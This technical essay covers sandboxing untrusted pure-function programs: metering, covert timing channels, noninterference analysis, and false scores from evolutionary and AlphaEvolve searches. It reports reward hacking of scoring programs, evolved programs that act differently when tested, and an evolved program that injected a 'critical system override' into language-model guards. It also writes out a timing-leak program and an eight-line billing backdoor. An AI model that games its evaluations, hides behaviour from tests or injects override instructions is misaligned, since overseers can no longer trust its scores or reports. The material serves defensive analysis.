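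How much a sandbox slows code down depends on the sandbox and what the code does. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that checks evidence about what software is running on other machines. Each type of machine needs different checking code, so whoever sends the evidence can supply that code as a WebAssembly module. For one type of processor, requests took 3.67 times as long as with ordinary machine code, but only 1.47 times as long when the host supplied fast cryptographic functions. For two other types, the modules were slightly faster than the software they replaced because they used a more efficient library.

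TrustMee also shows why a host might accept an imperfect sandbox. The existing software gives all checking code full access to the server, so a bug in any piece of it can compromise the whole system. With TrustMee, a malicious module would have to exploit a flaw in Wasmtime before it could reach the server. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues cite the Cranelift flaws of 2021 and 2023, and say that verification supports their assumption that modules can't escape but does not eliminate the risk of escape.

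Chlipala's point applies only to proofs of correctness, not to proofs that a program stays within its memory. Halting is also less of a drawback for mathematical code than for other programs, because a pure function leaves nothing half done when it is halted. The host loses only the answer and the time spent computing it.

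## Can a program that only computes still exhaust its host or leak secrets?

In the seven-operation language, a program can store 2 in cell `c3` and then repeat the instruction `c3 = mul c3 c3` forty times. The verifier accepts every line, but the memory needed depends on how the interpreter stores numbers. Python keeps whole numbers exact however long they grow. If the interpreter did the same, each squaring would double the number's length, and the final number would have about 2^40 binary digits, which fills 137 gigabytes. Double precision, the usual format for numbers with fractions, always takes 64 bits. Its largest value is just below 2^1024, so the tenth squaring gives "infinity" and the other thirty change nothing.

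| Squarings | Exact result | Memory for the exact result | Double precision (always 8 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^2 | 1 byte | 4 |
| 9 | 2^512 | about 64 bytes | 2^512 |
| 10 | 2^1,024 | about 128 bytes | infinity |
| 20 | 2^1,048,576 | 131 kilobytes | infinity |
| 30 | 2^(2^30) | 134 megabytes | infinity |
| 40 | 2^(2^40) | 137 gigabytes | infinity |

A host can avoid this by using double precision throughout, but double precision cannot represent every whole number above 2^53 (about nine quadrillion), which rules it out for much of number theory and cryptography. For those subjects, the host can allow exact integers up to a maximum length and stop any program that exceeds it.

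### Why a budget replaces a proof that the program ends

A program without loops always ends, as Necula and Lee's packet filters did, and the program above finishes after 41 steps. If every number takes 64 bits, each step takes a short, bounded time, so the host can calculate the longest possible running time from the program's length.

Loops remove this guarantee. Turing's argument supposes that a checker could always tell whether a program ends. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, loops forever if the verdict is "ends", and stops if the verdict is "runs forever". Either verdict would be wrong, so no such checker exists.

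The argument applies only to languages with unlimited memory. Four 64-bit cells can hold only 2^256 combinations of values, and a program that returns to an earlier combination at the same instruction will repeat itself forever. A checker could therefore determine in principle whether a program stops by following it until it stops or repeats. But 2^256 is about 10^77, which is too many combinations to check in practice, and proving that a program eventually stops doesn't help the host if it would run for a billion years first.

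The host needs a limit, which *metering* supplies. The runtime gives the program a budget, subtracts an amount for each instruction, and stops the program when the budget runs out. Ethereum, a blockchain network in which thousands of computers run the same programs, depends on metering. Its programs can contain unlimited loops, so a hostile or badly written one could otherwise run indefinitely and use up the network's computing power, as *RAGas* (2026) explains. Ethereum measures this budget in a unit called *gas*, and whoever submits a transaction states the most gas it may use. If the gas runs out, the network discards every change the program made but keeps the payment for the gas, according to *An Empirical Study of Gas Optimization Practices in Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026).

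*Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes two kinds of limit that the WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime offers. One is a budget of *fuel*, which works like gas. The same program with the same inputs and fuel normally stops at the same instruction every time. The other is a timer, which slows programs by around 10%. Counting fuel slows them more, and Bytecode Alliance developers have quoted measurements in which programs ran two to three times as fast with a timer as with fuel.

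With a timer, however, the result depends on how busy the machine is. The same program may finish on one run and fail on the next, so it no longer behaves as a pure function. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* therefore recommends fuel to hosts that need repeatable results. It also suggests reserving a module's maximum memory before the program starts, for the same reason.

### When one instruction does a trillion multiplications

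A limit on the number of steps protects the host only if the count reflects how much work each operation takes. Multiplying two `n × n` matrices by the ordinary method takes `n³` multiplications of single numbers, which is 1,000 for `10 × 10` matrices and a trillion for `10,000 × 10,000` matrices. If the runtime counts a matrix product of any size as one step, a program can keep the host busy for years within a small limit. A timer doesn't help if the runtime can check it only between operations. The runtime has to calculate the step count from the sizes of the matrices just before multiplying them, or the language has to fix those sizes in advance.

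Wasmtime's *VariableOperatorCost* lists charges of this kind, including extra fuel for every byte that an instruction copies and every page of memory that a program requests. These amounts can change between versions. In a May 2026 discussion of such a change, preserved in Bytecode Alliance's *git-wasmtime* (2026), a developer wrote that the project had never guaranteed what one unit of fuel means. Some programs are therefore likely to need a different fuel limit after a host upgrades its runtime.

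Prices are hard to get right even when they depend on the inputs. Ethereum's built-in MODEXP operation raises one large number to the power of another and returns the remainder after dividing by a third. Its old price rose with the length of the exponent and with the square of the length of the base or divisor, whichever was longer. Sobczak, Moraczyński and Maceo (2025), in *EIP-7883*, still found inputs that took far more computing than the price reflected. One transaction could take up most of the time available for processing a block, which is a batch of transactions. *Ethereum's highly anticipated Fusaka upgrade went live on December 3, 2025* describes the fix, which raised the prices and limited each of the three numbers to 8,192 bits.

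Much simpler operations have the same problem on some software. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *Compute operations to reprice in EIP-7904* compares the programs that run Ethereum and looks for operations that process less than 60 million gas a second. On the slowest program, Besu, an operation that multiplies two numbers and takes a remainder processed 20.6 million gas a second, while the next slowest program processed 57 million. A test of whether two numbers are equal also fell well short of 60 million. A host that copies somebody else's price list may therefore underestimate how long an operation takes on its own machine, and should time each operation itself on the worst inputs it can find.

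Time and memory also need separate limits, since the forty squarings use few steps but an enormous amount of memory. Ethereum combines every resource into a single amount of gas. According to *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026), this works only if programs keep using the resources in the same proportions. A limit on each run also does not limit the number of runs. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, whose server uses fuel to limit code that an attacker may have supplied, note that a real deployment might need further controls on repeated requests.

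### Work that nobody charges to the program

Budgets protect a host much less once programs can use its files or network. Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* that neither Wasmtime nor Wasmer, another popular runtime, effectively limited a module's use of these resources. In several tests, a module using at most 5% of the processor cut the disk speed available to everything else on the machine by more than 98%.

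Ordinary quotas miss some of the work a module causes. When a module requests a file operation, the operating system does much of the work in its own components and doesn't attribute all of it to the module. In one test, the unattributed work took up about 40% of the machine's processor capacity. Yu and colleagues suggest monitoring how often programs make certain requests, but concede that an administrator would have to work out the right limits for each application.

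A module with an empty import list cannot make any of these requests. It can use only processor time and memory, and the host can limit both. Yu and colleagues' objection that fuel is unsuitable for servers that run for months hardly matters for a function that calculates one answer and finishes. The host must also limit the total across modules, because a hundred modules with 4 gigabytes each can fill its memory.

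### Lampson's confinement problem

Yu and colleagues also note that programs might use the same file operations to send information secretly. Lampson (1973) gave the classic description of this kind of harm in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer gives confidential data to a service, a program that somebody else owns. The *confinement problem* is to prevent the service from passing that data to anyone but the customer. A sandbox already stops the service from reading other data in memory, so the problem concerns only the data the customer hands over. Lampson points out that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a customer who gets a wrong answer at least has evidence of it.

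He sorts the possible leaks into three groups:

- **Storage.** The service writes the data somewhere that its owner can read later, such as a file or its own memory.
- **Legitimate channels.** The service hides the data in something it is supposed to send. Lampson's example is the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy.
- **Covert channels.** The service uses something that nobody intended for communication. It might work the machine hard to signal a 1 and lightly to signal a 0, while another program watches how fast the machine responds.

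A pure function that starts with fresh memory each time cannot leak a secret through storage. Its legitimate channel is its answer, which can hide a good deal of information. A double-precision number has 52 binary digits after the leading one. A program could replace the last 20 digits with a secret number of up to a million and change the answer by less than one part in four billion. This is a leak only if the answer reaches someone who shouldn't have the secret, for instance if the host publishes its results or reports them to the producer.

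A program can still leak secrets through covert channels even if its answer contains nothing secret. According to Lampson, any effect the program has on the machine, however small, can carry information reliably with a suitable code, although the rate may be very low.

### How arithmetic reveals its inputs

A loop that runs once for each unit of a secret number takes longer when the number is larger, and even a single multiplication can take longer for some numbers than for others. A *subnormal* number is so close to zero (below about 2 × 10^-308 in double precision) that the processor stores it in a special form. Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2015) found in *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing* that the time an x86 processor takes to add or multiply could vary a hundredfold depending on the numbers. In one demonstration, the same code took 0.204 seconds with normal numbers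 and 4.332 seconds with subnormal ones.

The seven-operation language is enough to exploit this. Suppose `c0` holds a secret that is either 0 or 1, and `c1` holds 1.

```
c2 = set 1e-310
c2 = mul c2 c0
c3 = mul c2 c1      (repeated 100,000 times)
c3 = set 5
```

If the secret is 0, the repeated line multiplies zero by one, which is fast. If the secret is 1, it multiplies a subnormal number, which is slow on an affected processor. The answer is 5 in both cases. The program passes the allowlist and is a pure function, but an observer who times it may still be able to work out the secret.

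Andrysco and colleagues used these timing differences in practical attacks on the Firefox browser and on a database designed to protect privacy. A host can set many processors to treat subnormal numbers as zero, which slightly reduces accuracy. But Kohlbrenner and Shacham, in *On the effectiveness of mitigations against floating-point timing channels*, found other groups of numbers that processors handle faster or slower, and these groups differ between processors.

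*MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example from machine learning. The study measured how long it took to train a model with *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the published model. From the training time alone, an observer could detect an extra record in 29% of the cases where it was present, with false alarms in 0.2% of the others. If the observer had only the published model, the privacy guarantee would have limited the detection rate to about 0.22%. The datasets had only about three records, so one more made an unusually large difference. With a million records, a single run would reveal much less about any one of them.

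### Who has to be watching

A pure function cannot measure time, because its answer could then differ between a fast run and a slow one with the same inputs. It can send a signal through its running time, but it cannot detect a signal sent that way. A host that lets two programs run at once and share memory removes this protection, because one program can count steadily while the other reads the count as a clock.

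The leak requires an observer outside the program who can measure how long it takes, such as a customer waiting for a reply over the network, another program on the same machine, or the company that owns the machine. The observer must also be able to connect the time with the secret. A producer who sends a program to a host and hears nothing back learns nothing, however much the running time varies. But if the host reports each program's score and running time to the producer, as an automated search might, the producer has what it needs to infer the secret.

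### Testing whether a secret can affect the answer

*Noninterference* is the exact property that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. For a program `f` with a public input `p` and a secret input `s`, it requires that

`f(p, s₁) = f(p, s₂)` for every `p`, `s₁` and `s₂`.

The same definition covers tampering if we replace "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted". A pure function can still violate noninterference. For example, a program that returns `2 * s` is pure but completely reveals the secret `s`.

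Testing cannot establish the property, because it concerns every pair of possible runs. By Rice's theorem, a sound analysis has to reject some harmless programs. Scherer, Blaabjerg and colleagues (2025), in *WANILLA*, describe the first automatic analysis for WebAssembly that is sound and works entirely before the program runs. It proceeds as follows:

1. The user labels each input as secret or public and states which data must be public at the end, or when the module calls an outside function.
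2. Wanilla marks the secret inputs. If an instruction uses a marked value, it marks the result as well.
3. If a marked value decides which branch the program takes, Wanilla marks everything the program writes until the branches meet again. This catches programs that reveal a secret without copying it, such as one that returns 1 if the secret is positive and 0 otherwise.
4. Where the branches meet, it compares the values that different runs could have produced. It removes the mark if all the runs agree, and adds one if a value differs because only one branch changed it.
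5. An automatic solver tries to derive a marked value in a place that must be public. If it proves that no derivation exists, the program is noninterferent.

Comparing values lets Wanilla accept programs that simpler methods reject:

```
if s != 0: s = 0
return s
```

Whether the program changes `s` depends on the secret, so an analysis that only tracks marks would raise an alarm. But `s` always ends as 0, so Wanilla removes the mark.

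Scherer and colleagues tested Wanilla on 57 small modules, averaging only 17 instructions each, and it gave the right result in all 311 test cases. It also proved all ten programs in an existing collection noninterferent, including two for which an earlier tool, RAPID, gave no result. For real programs with thousands of instructions, the standard solver sometimes failed to finish within seven hours, so Scherer and colleagues wrote a faster but less precise one, which raised false alarms in 113 of the 311 small cases.

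With this solver, Wanilla correctly classified four real blockchain programs, mostly lotteries, in which an attacker might predict the supposedly random draw. The largest had 16,538 instructions and took 222 seconds to analyze. One competing tool missed the flaws in two of the four, and another missed a flaw that only a few inputs would trigger.

Numerical programs are difficult for Wanilla because it treats the result of any floating-point calculation as unknown. It still tracks the marks correctly, but it can rarely remove one by showing that two results are equal. Its guarantee also doesn't cover running time or whether the program finishes. The program that always returns 5 is noninterferent by this definition, even though its running time reveals the secret.

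### What the defences cost

Limits on time and memory keep a program from exhausting its host, but they slow programs down, and a limit that stops hostile programs will also stop some useful ones before they return an answer. Hitting a limit can also leak a secret. If a program loops forever when a secret digit is 1 and returns an answer when it is 0, anyone who sees the error message learns the digit.

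To hide the running time, a host can release every reply after a fixed delay, such as one second, and send the same standard reply if the program hasn't finished by then. The result of a 10-millisecond calculation then takes a hundred times as long to arrive. The processor can do other work in the meantime, but other programs on the same machine may be able to detect when it becomes free. Lampson proposed having the system slow programs down or create unnecessary disk activity to hide such differences, and acknowledged that this might be very inefficient. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 paper by the security researcher Steven Lipner as concluding that closing covert channels imposes a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

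Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept a leak but limit its size. If the host releases replies only after 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds, the delay can reveal at most two binary digits per run. That leak is acceptable if the secret is long and the program sees it only once. A thousand runs on the same secret could reveal up to 2,000 binary digits, so the host also has to limit the number of runs.

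Programmers can instead write code that performs the same steps whatever the data. Kirschte and colleagues rebuilt their training method with arithmetic that takes a fixed time and loops that always go through every record. The running time still reveals the number of records, because a larger dataset takes longer. Adding dummy records up to a fixed total fails if an attacker can choose a dataset twice that size, so the researchers calculated an upper limit on the remaining leak. A host can't assume a stranger's program is written this way, and would have to check the compiled code.

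The most reliable defence is to keep the secret out of the program's inputs. A program that plans delivery routes needs addresses and parcel sizes but not the customers' names. When a calculation needs confidential data, such as a patient's test results, the host can withhold both the answers and the running times from the producer, but the producer then loses feedback that would help to improve the program.

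## What changes when the program was produced by search?

The feedback that improves an evolved program also rewards programs that exploit any mistake in how the search measures them. If the scoring program overrates certain bad candidates, those candidates become parents, and their descendants get better at exploiting the mistake, even if nobody intends any harm. A programmer who noticed the mistake would probably fix it, but the search selects candidates by their scores, whether or not the improvement is real.

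The host's verifier can become a target in the same way. Suppose a search runs the verifier on every candidate and discards those it rejects. If breaking the safety policy improves a candidate's score, the search then favors candidates whose violations the verifier misses.

### Rare flaws in a large search

At their fastest, Real and colleagues' processor cores each evaluated 10,000 AutoML-Zero programs a second. A search that kept up this speed on 1,000 cores for five days would get through

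10,000 × 1,000 × 432,000 seconds = 4.32 trillion candidates.

Suppose that one candidate in a thousand could raise its score by breaking the policy, and that the verifier misses one in a million of these violations. Then one candidate in a billion breaks the policy and passes the verifier, or about 4,300 in the whole search. If such candidates were a thousand times rarer, the expected number would be about four, and the chance of at least one would still be nearly 99%.

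This calculation assumes that the cores never slow down, the candidates are independent and the odds stay the same. Most candidates in a real search are near copies of earlier ones, so the search explores far fewer than 4.3 trillion different programs and may never come near a particular flaw.

Ordinary testing gives little reassurance when a search produces many candidate programs. STELP, which restricts Python, blocked all 470 unsafe programs in its published test, but a verifier that missed one violation in 200 would still block all 470 about one time in ten. A proof of soundness covers every candidate, however many there are, provided its assumptions hold.

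### What selection adds

Once a candidate benefits from a flaw, selection makes the problem much worse than random sampling would, because it copies that candidate. Suppose that one program in an AutoML-Zero worker's population of 100 exploits a flaw and has the highest score. The worker chooses each parent by drawing ten programs and taking the highest scorer, so this program has a one-in-ten chance of being chosen each time. It stays in the population for 100 draws, so it will have about ten offspring, and the chance that it has none is about 1 in 38,000. At 10,000 programs a second, those 100 draws take a hundredth of a second. Offspring that inherit the exploit are selected in the same way, and the workers then exchange them with one another.

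Selection also helps a search reach flaws that require several changes. If an exploit needs two changes, each with odds of 1 in 100,000, random sampling has to hit both at once, which takes about 10 billion attempts. If the first change raises the score a little by itself, a search finds it after about 100,000 attempts, copies it, and finds the second after about 100,000 more. This advantage mostly disappears if the first change doesn't raise the score by itself.

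A search keeps only the flaws that raise a program's score. A program that writes past the end of a vector and crashes the scoring program gets no score and is discarded, while one that happens to overwrite its own score with a larger number spreads. Mistakes in the scoring program are therefore the most likely to be exploited. Code that reads the host's files is unlikely to spread unless something in those files raises the score.

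AlphaEvolve usually needs only thousands of programs, but that number may understate the danger. Georgiev and colleagues explain that each program may itself examine millions of mathematical objects in its allotted time. If 5,000 programs try a million objects each, that makes five billion chances to find a flaw in the scoring program. The language model also doesn't make its changes at random, and those changes may draw on existing knowledge of common weaknesses in scoring programs.

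### Earlier cases from digital evolution

Researchers knew about this problem long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms doing things their designers hadn't expected. In one, a search for ways to repair faulty software compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to that candidate and others. If the candidates had been pure functions, none of them could have deleted the files.

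In another case, a search for a way to brake aircraft as they landed found forces so large that the number overflowed in the simulator. The simulator recorded the forces as zero and gave a perfect score, though they would have killed a real pilot. An allowlist would not have helped, since the program only had to return a number.

In a third account, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed the faster ones. The programs evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves during the test, while continuing as before elsewhere. A host that tests a program before using it could be misled in the same way.

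People remember and submit such stories because they are striking, so the collection doesn't show how often searches go wrong.

### How AlphaEvolve's programs got false scores

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve. It appeared in the first problem they tried, which required a function with certain areas under its curve. The scoring program estimated the areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

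For example, the function sin²(10πx) averages one half between 0 and 1. But a scoring program that samples it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on will get zero every time and compute an area of zero under the curve. The function uses only multiplication and a sine. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, whose areas a computer can add up without sampling. They didn't rerun this problem with that restriction, but it worked well on related ones.

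Another problem asked how few triangles a large graph can contain, given the proportion of its pairs of vertices that are joined by edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each plotted as a point on a chart of triangles against edges. The scoring program joined these points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area underneath. But the true curve of minimum triangles bulges upwards in places, so a straight line can pass below it, through combinations that no graph can have. The search placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its score beat the proven optimum.

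The researchers fixed the scoring program by drawing a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right. Removing edges from a graph cannot create triangles, and adding edges cannot create them faster than that slope, so the true curve never rises above either line. The new scoring program could underrate a set of graphs but never overrate it, so it was sound in the same sense as a verifier. The search then converged on the correct curve. The researchers had noticed the mistake because they already knew the answer. On an open problem, they might have mistaken the false score for a discovery.

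The researchers couldn't dismiss every surprising score, however. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what they believed to be the exact answer. This time the researchers were wrong, because they had overlooked a consequence of the requirement that the roots add up to zero. Another mathematician later proved the inequalities that the new results suggested.

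A search can also produce a program that does what the score rewards but falls short of the full task. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that places as few rectangular tiles as possible on a square grid, leaving one bare square in every row and column. They asked for a solution for every grid size, but scored the programs only on grids whose side length is a perfect square, such as 36 by 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those sizes, but its program gave inconsistent results on others.

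The most elaborate case was a logic puzzle in which cheap language models played three guards, and the evolved program had to question them to find a $110 prize. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but the program earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood its complicated questions. Later versions tried to manipulate the guards. The best one announced a "critical system override", told the guard to answer truthfully whatever its role, and earned the full $110. It did this only by asking questions and choosing a door, without breaking into anything. AlphaEvolve's language model had proposed the attack in its notes, so the search didn't find it by accident.

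### A pure function with a clock among its inputs

The clearest evidence that purity doesn't prevent cheating comes from algebraic geometry. Shapes defined by equations can have singular points, for example where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians remove these by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which gives each stage a rank that keeps falling but can't fall forever. For some kinds of shape in four or more dimensions, nobody has found a ranking function that always works.

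*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for candidate ranking functions in a simplified setting. The evolved part was a pure function that took a list of numbers describing a singular point and returned a rank. Fixed code outside it carried out the blow-ups and checked whether the rank fell.

In the first few runs, the evolved functions exploited inputs that changed with time, such as the number of extra pieces that blow-ups had added to the shape so far. A function that returned 100 minus that number would fall at every step, whatever the shape, but it would only be counting steps and would not show whether the process ends.

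Bérczi restricted the inputs and added a test that the same inputs always give the same output. The test alone would not stop the function that subtracts from 100, because that function gives the same rank whenever the count is the same. The designer has to remove the count from the inputs to stop it. Deciding which inputs to remove takes some judgement, because several that Bérczi kept also depend on a record of earlier blow-ups, which mathematicians use for legitimate reasons.

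### Comparing the defences

People who run such searches rely mainly on three defences: recalculating results exactly, testing programs on new cases, and keeping the scoring code separate from the evolving code. The table compares these defences with a purity check, using the cases above.

| Source of the false score | Purity check | Exact arithmetic | New test cases | Separate scoring code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
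| Deleted answer files | Prevents it | No help | Reveal it | Prevents it if the program can't reach the files |
| Overflow in the landing simulator | No help | Prevents it | No help in the same simulator | No help |
| Areas estimated from a few samples | No help | No help | Reveal it if the sampling points change | No help |
| Straight lines below the true curve | No help | No help | No help | No help |
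| Ranking function that counts steps | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Tilings scored only on perfect squares | No help | No help | Reveal it if they include other sizes | No help |

For the straight lines and the step counter, somebody had to understand the problem well enough to correct the scoring rule or the inputs.

### Recalculating the answer exactly

Exact arithmetic works best when a theorem states what makes an answer correct, as in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026). Multiplying two very large `n × n` matrices takes about `n³` operations by the ordinary method and about `n^ω` by the best possible one, but nobody knows the value of ω. Dupont and colleagues lowered the upper limit on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177, partly by using AlphaEvolve to improve the program that searched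 for a solution.

That program adjusted nearly seven million numbers using ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result. The improvement was only 0.000162, so rounding errors could matter. The researchers therefore checked the final solution separately:

1. They rounded its numbers to exact fractions.
2. They recalculated everything that depends on those numbers, again with exact fractions.
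3. They replaced each logarithm with a fraction slightly above or below it, whichever made the required condition harder to meet.
4. They confirmed that the condition still held.

For instance, one side of the condition has to reach 8 × log₂ 7, which is about 22.45884, so reaching 22.4589 is enough. A few quantities have no direct formula, so the solution includes extra numbers that prove a limit on each, much as proof-carrying code includes a proof.

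An earlier theorem guarantees that any solution meeting the condition proves the limit on ω, whether it came from a person, an evolved program or a lucky guess.

Exact calculation is slow, so a search that scores many candidates may need a faster method. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast scoring program that used floating-point numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. A search can use the fast program throughout and check only the best candidates with the slow one. A rigorous check may also give a slightly weaker result. They estimated the volume of a three-dimensional "sofa" that can pass through a twisting corridor at 1.84, but could guarantee only 1.81. That was still larger than the earlier candidates, at about 1.77.

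Recalculation does not correct a wrong formula. The function sin²(10πx) is exactly zero at every sampling point, and exact arithmetic would confirm that.

### Testing on new cases

A held-out test uses cases that played no part in the search. This test is necessary even if the scoring program contains no mistakes, because a large search can succeed by luck. A program that guesses at random has one chance in 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, of answering 40 yes-or-no questions correctly. Among 4.3 trillion such programs, about four would get a perfect score. Each of those four would get about 20 right on 40 new questions.

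The new cases should also differ in kind from the old ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design small classifiers that detect when someone asks a language model for help with a cyberattack. No request appeared in both the training and the test data, and the tests included situations missing from training, such as very long inputs. One evolved classifier still outperformed the standard designs. However, the researchers' methods did little against attackers who adapted their requests to get past the classifier, and a fixed set of new cases cannot represent such attackers.

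In Bérczi's work, one evolved ranking function made no mistakes on 71 singular points, but he then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. He enlarged the test set to 100 difficult cases, including the counterexamples, and evolved a new function that passed them all. Because the search used those 100 cases, they are not independent evidence about the new function.

### Keeping the scoring code out of reach

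AlphaEvolve lets users mark the part of a file that may evolve and leave the rest fixed. In Bérczi's project, the simulator, the inputs and the scoring stayed outside the marked part, so the language model could not raise its scores by rewriting the scoring rule.

But the marking limits only what the model can edit, not what the resulting program can do when it runs. If a Python candidate runs in the same process as the scoring code, it may be able to reach that code's variables, just as formulas escaped from asteval and simpleeval. Candidates should therefore run in a sandbox or be written in a closed language. This is where a purity check is most useful to a search, because a candidate that can only return a number cannot change the code that scores it.

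### When the host did not run the search

A host that receives a finished program usually cannot tell how the producer scored it. Separating the scoring code leaves no trace in the program, so the host would have to trust the producer's claim to have done so. The host would also have to trust the producer about a held-out test, because the producer may have tried hundreds of programs on it and reported only the best result.

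The host can run its own tests, and this takes little computation because it has one program to test instead of trillions. If the producer has never seen the test cases, the search cannot have adapted to them. This advantage disappears if the host reports the scores and the producer sends back improved versions, because the host's tests then become part of the scoring program. The host also needs correct answers to compare with, and it may want the program because it doesn't have them.

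Exact rechecking remains fully useful to a host that knows what makes an answer correct, because the host can write its own checker and ignore the program's history. But the host needs the solution and any numbers that prove it correct. When Dupont and colleagues announced their result, they were still preparing to release their solution and checking code. Each check also covers only one answer, so a host that runs the program on new inputs has to check each new answer.

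It helps if producers publish their scoring programs, because others can then find errors in them. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reused several of AlphaEvolve's problems and found typos in one of the published scoring functions, which had changed the problem it measured. After correcting them, Wang and colleagues could no longer compare their results on that problem directly with AlphaEvolve's. To score packings of 26 circles in a square, they used a program from another project that let circles overlap by up to a millionth. A search can gain a little from this by making every circle slightly too large. Their best packing still beat AlphaEvolve's after they reduced every radius by a millionth, which lowered the sum of the radii by only 0.000026, and anyone with the coordinates can repeat that check.

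The producer may have used the host's safety verifier during the search. If so, any violation that survived is one that this verifier misses, so running it again will not reveal the problem. A second verifier, written independently, will catch the violation unless it has the same flaw. If the host's verifier is publicly available, the host should assume that the search used it, and should rely on it only if it has been proved sound or is backed by a second verifier.

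## Can a verified pure function hide harm in its answers?

A producer who wants to harm a host doesn't have to defeat the verifier if the host acts on the program's answers. A pure function that returns 40 changes nothing itself, but the host may then use its own authority to turn a vehicle's wheels by 40 degrees, pay somebody $40, put a patient in risk group 40 or print the answer on a screen. Because the answer determines what the host does, the program can trigger any action that the host would take in response to a number. Evolved programs can return misleading answers without anyone intending it, but a malicious producer can also choose when the answer will be wrong and who will benefit.

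### Text that a web page obeys

Displaying an answer on a web page can run code hidden in it. If a page assigns text from a WebAssembly module to the `innerHTML` property, the browser treats the text as part of the page, and the text can include instructions that run JavaScript. Passing the text to `eval` runs it directly. The module needs no access to the page in either case, because the page's own code inserts or runs the text.

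*WALMA* (Draissi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) states that thousands of websites pass module data that an attacker could control to unsafe places such as `innerHTML`, citing an earlier study with which it shares two authors, *Wemby's Web* (Davi, Johns and colleagues, 2025). That study examined 37,797 domains and found that 29,411 (77.81%) fully trusted data from sources that an attacker might control. According to *WebAssembly Under the Microscope*, an account by paluno, one of the research institutes involved, these sites load data into their modules without adequately checking its source.

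The 77.81% therefore describes what goes into the modules. As for what comes out, Davi and colleagues write in their summary that pages "frequently" pass module data to `eval` or `innerHTML`, but they give no number. "Thousands" is plausible for a sample of this size, but the 77.81% does not show that an attacker could take over three quarters of these sites. If the producer is honest, an attack also needs a memory error in the module that lets a specially made input overwrite text the page will later use.

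The researchers found such an error in Zoom that an attacker could have exploited with manipulated video data, paluno reports. *An Analysis of Modern Web Security Vulnerabilities Inside WebAssembly Applications* (2026) describes test websites with deliberately faulty modules. On one site, an overflow inside the module changed the text of a database query. The module never left its sandbox, but the host ran the altered query.

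Draissi and colleagues built a tool that looks for overwritten regions in a module's memory. It gave the right verdict in 95% to 100% of cases for four of the five faulty programs they tested, but it misses changes of a single byte. It would also do little against a malicious producer, whose module can return harmful text without corrupting any memory.

A host can prevent a function from returning a script in its answers by accepting only numbers and displaying them as plain text, but those numbers can still be wrong.

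### A backdoor in eight lines

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a program shows only on inputs its producer chose. One can be written in the seven-operation language. Suppose a company charges customers for transferring data and gets its billing function from a stranger. The number of bytes is in `c0`, as a 64-bit whole number, and the price per byte is in `c1`. At 3 billionths of a cent per byte, 5 terabytes cost $150. A program without a backdoor needs only `c3 = mul c0 c1`, but the stranger supplies eight instructions. The table shows what each instruction stores for a transfer of 5,000,000,418,273 bytes and for a transfer two bytes larger, if the interpreter stores whole numbers exactly.

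| Instruction | 5,000,000,418,273 bytes | Two bytes more |
|---|---|---|
| `c3 = mul c0 c1` | 15,000,001,254,819 | 15,000,001,254,825 |
| `c2 = set 5000000418273` | 5,000,000,418,273 | 5,000,000,418,273 |
| `c1 = sub c0 c2` | 0 | 2 |
| `c2 = sub c2 c0` | 0 | -2 |
| `c2 = max c1 c2` | 0 | 2 |
| `c1 = set 1` | 1 | 1 |
| `c2 = min c1 c2` | 0 | 1 |
| `c3 = mul c3 c2` | 0 | 15,000,001,254,825 |

The middle lines work out how far the input is from the secret number and reduce the distance to 0 or 1. The last line multiplies the charge by the result. A customer who knows the secret can add a few bytes to a large transfer to make it exactly the right size and pay nothing. Everyone else pays the correct amount. All eight instructions are on the allowlist, and the program is a pure function.

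Random testing has almost no chance of finding this. There are 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19, so the probability that a billion different random tests include the secret one is

10^9 / 2^64 ≈ 5.4 × 10^-11,

which is about 5 in 100 billion. Testing every input at a rate of a billion a second would take 585 years. A tester who knows that no customer transfers more than 10 terabytes can do better, because a billion tests within that range would find the secret with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The producer could respond by making the backdoor depend on two inputs, such as the size of the transfer and its exact time.

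Anyone who reads the program will find the backdoor much sooner, because a price calculation has no use for the number 5,000,000,418,273. Requiring a proof of *functional correctness*, which means that a program computes exactly the function in its specification, would also rule out the backdoor. The eight-line program has no such proof because it disagrees with "bytes times price" on one input. But many tasks have no such specification. No formula specifies which photographs show a stop sign or which borrowers will repay a loan, so a host has nothing to compare the program with.

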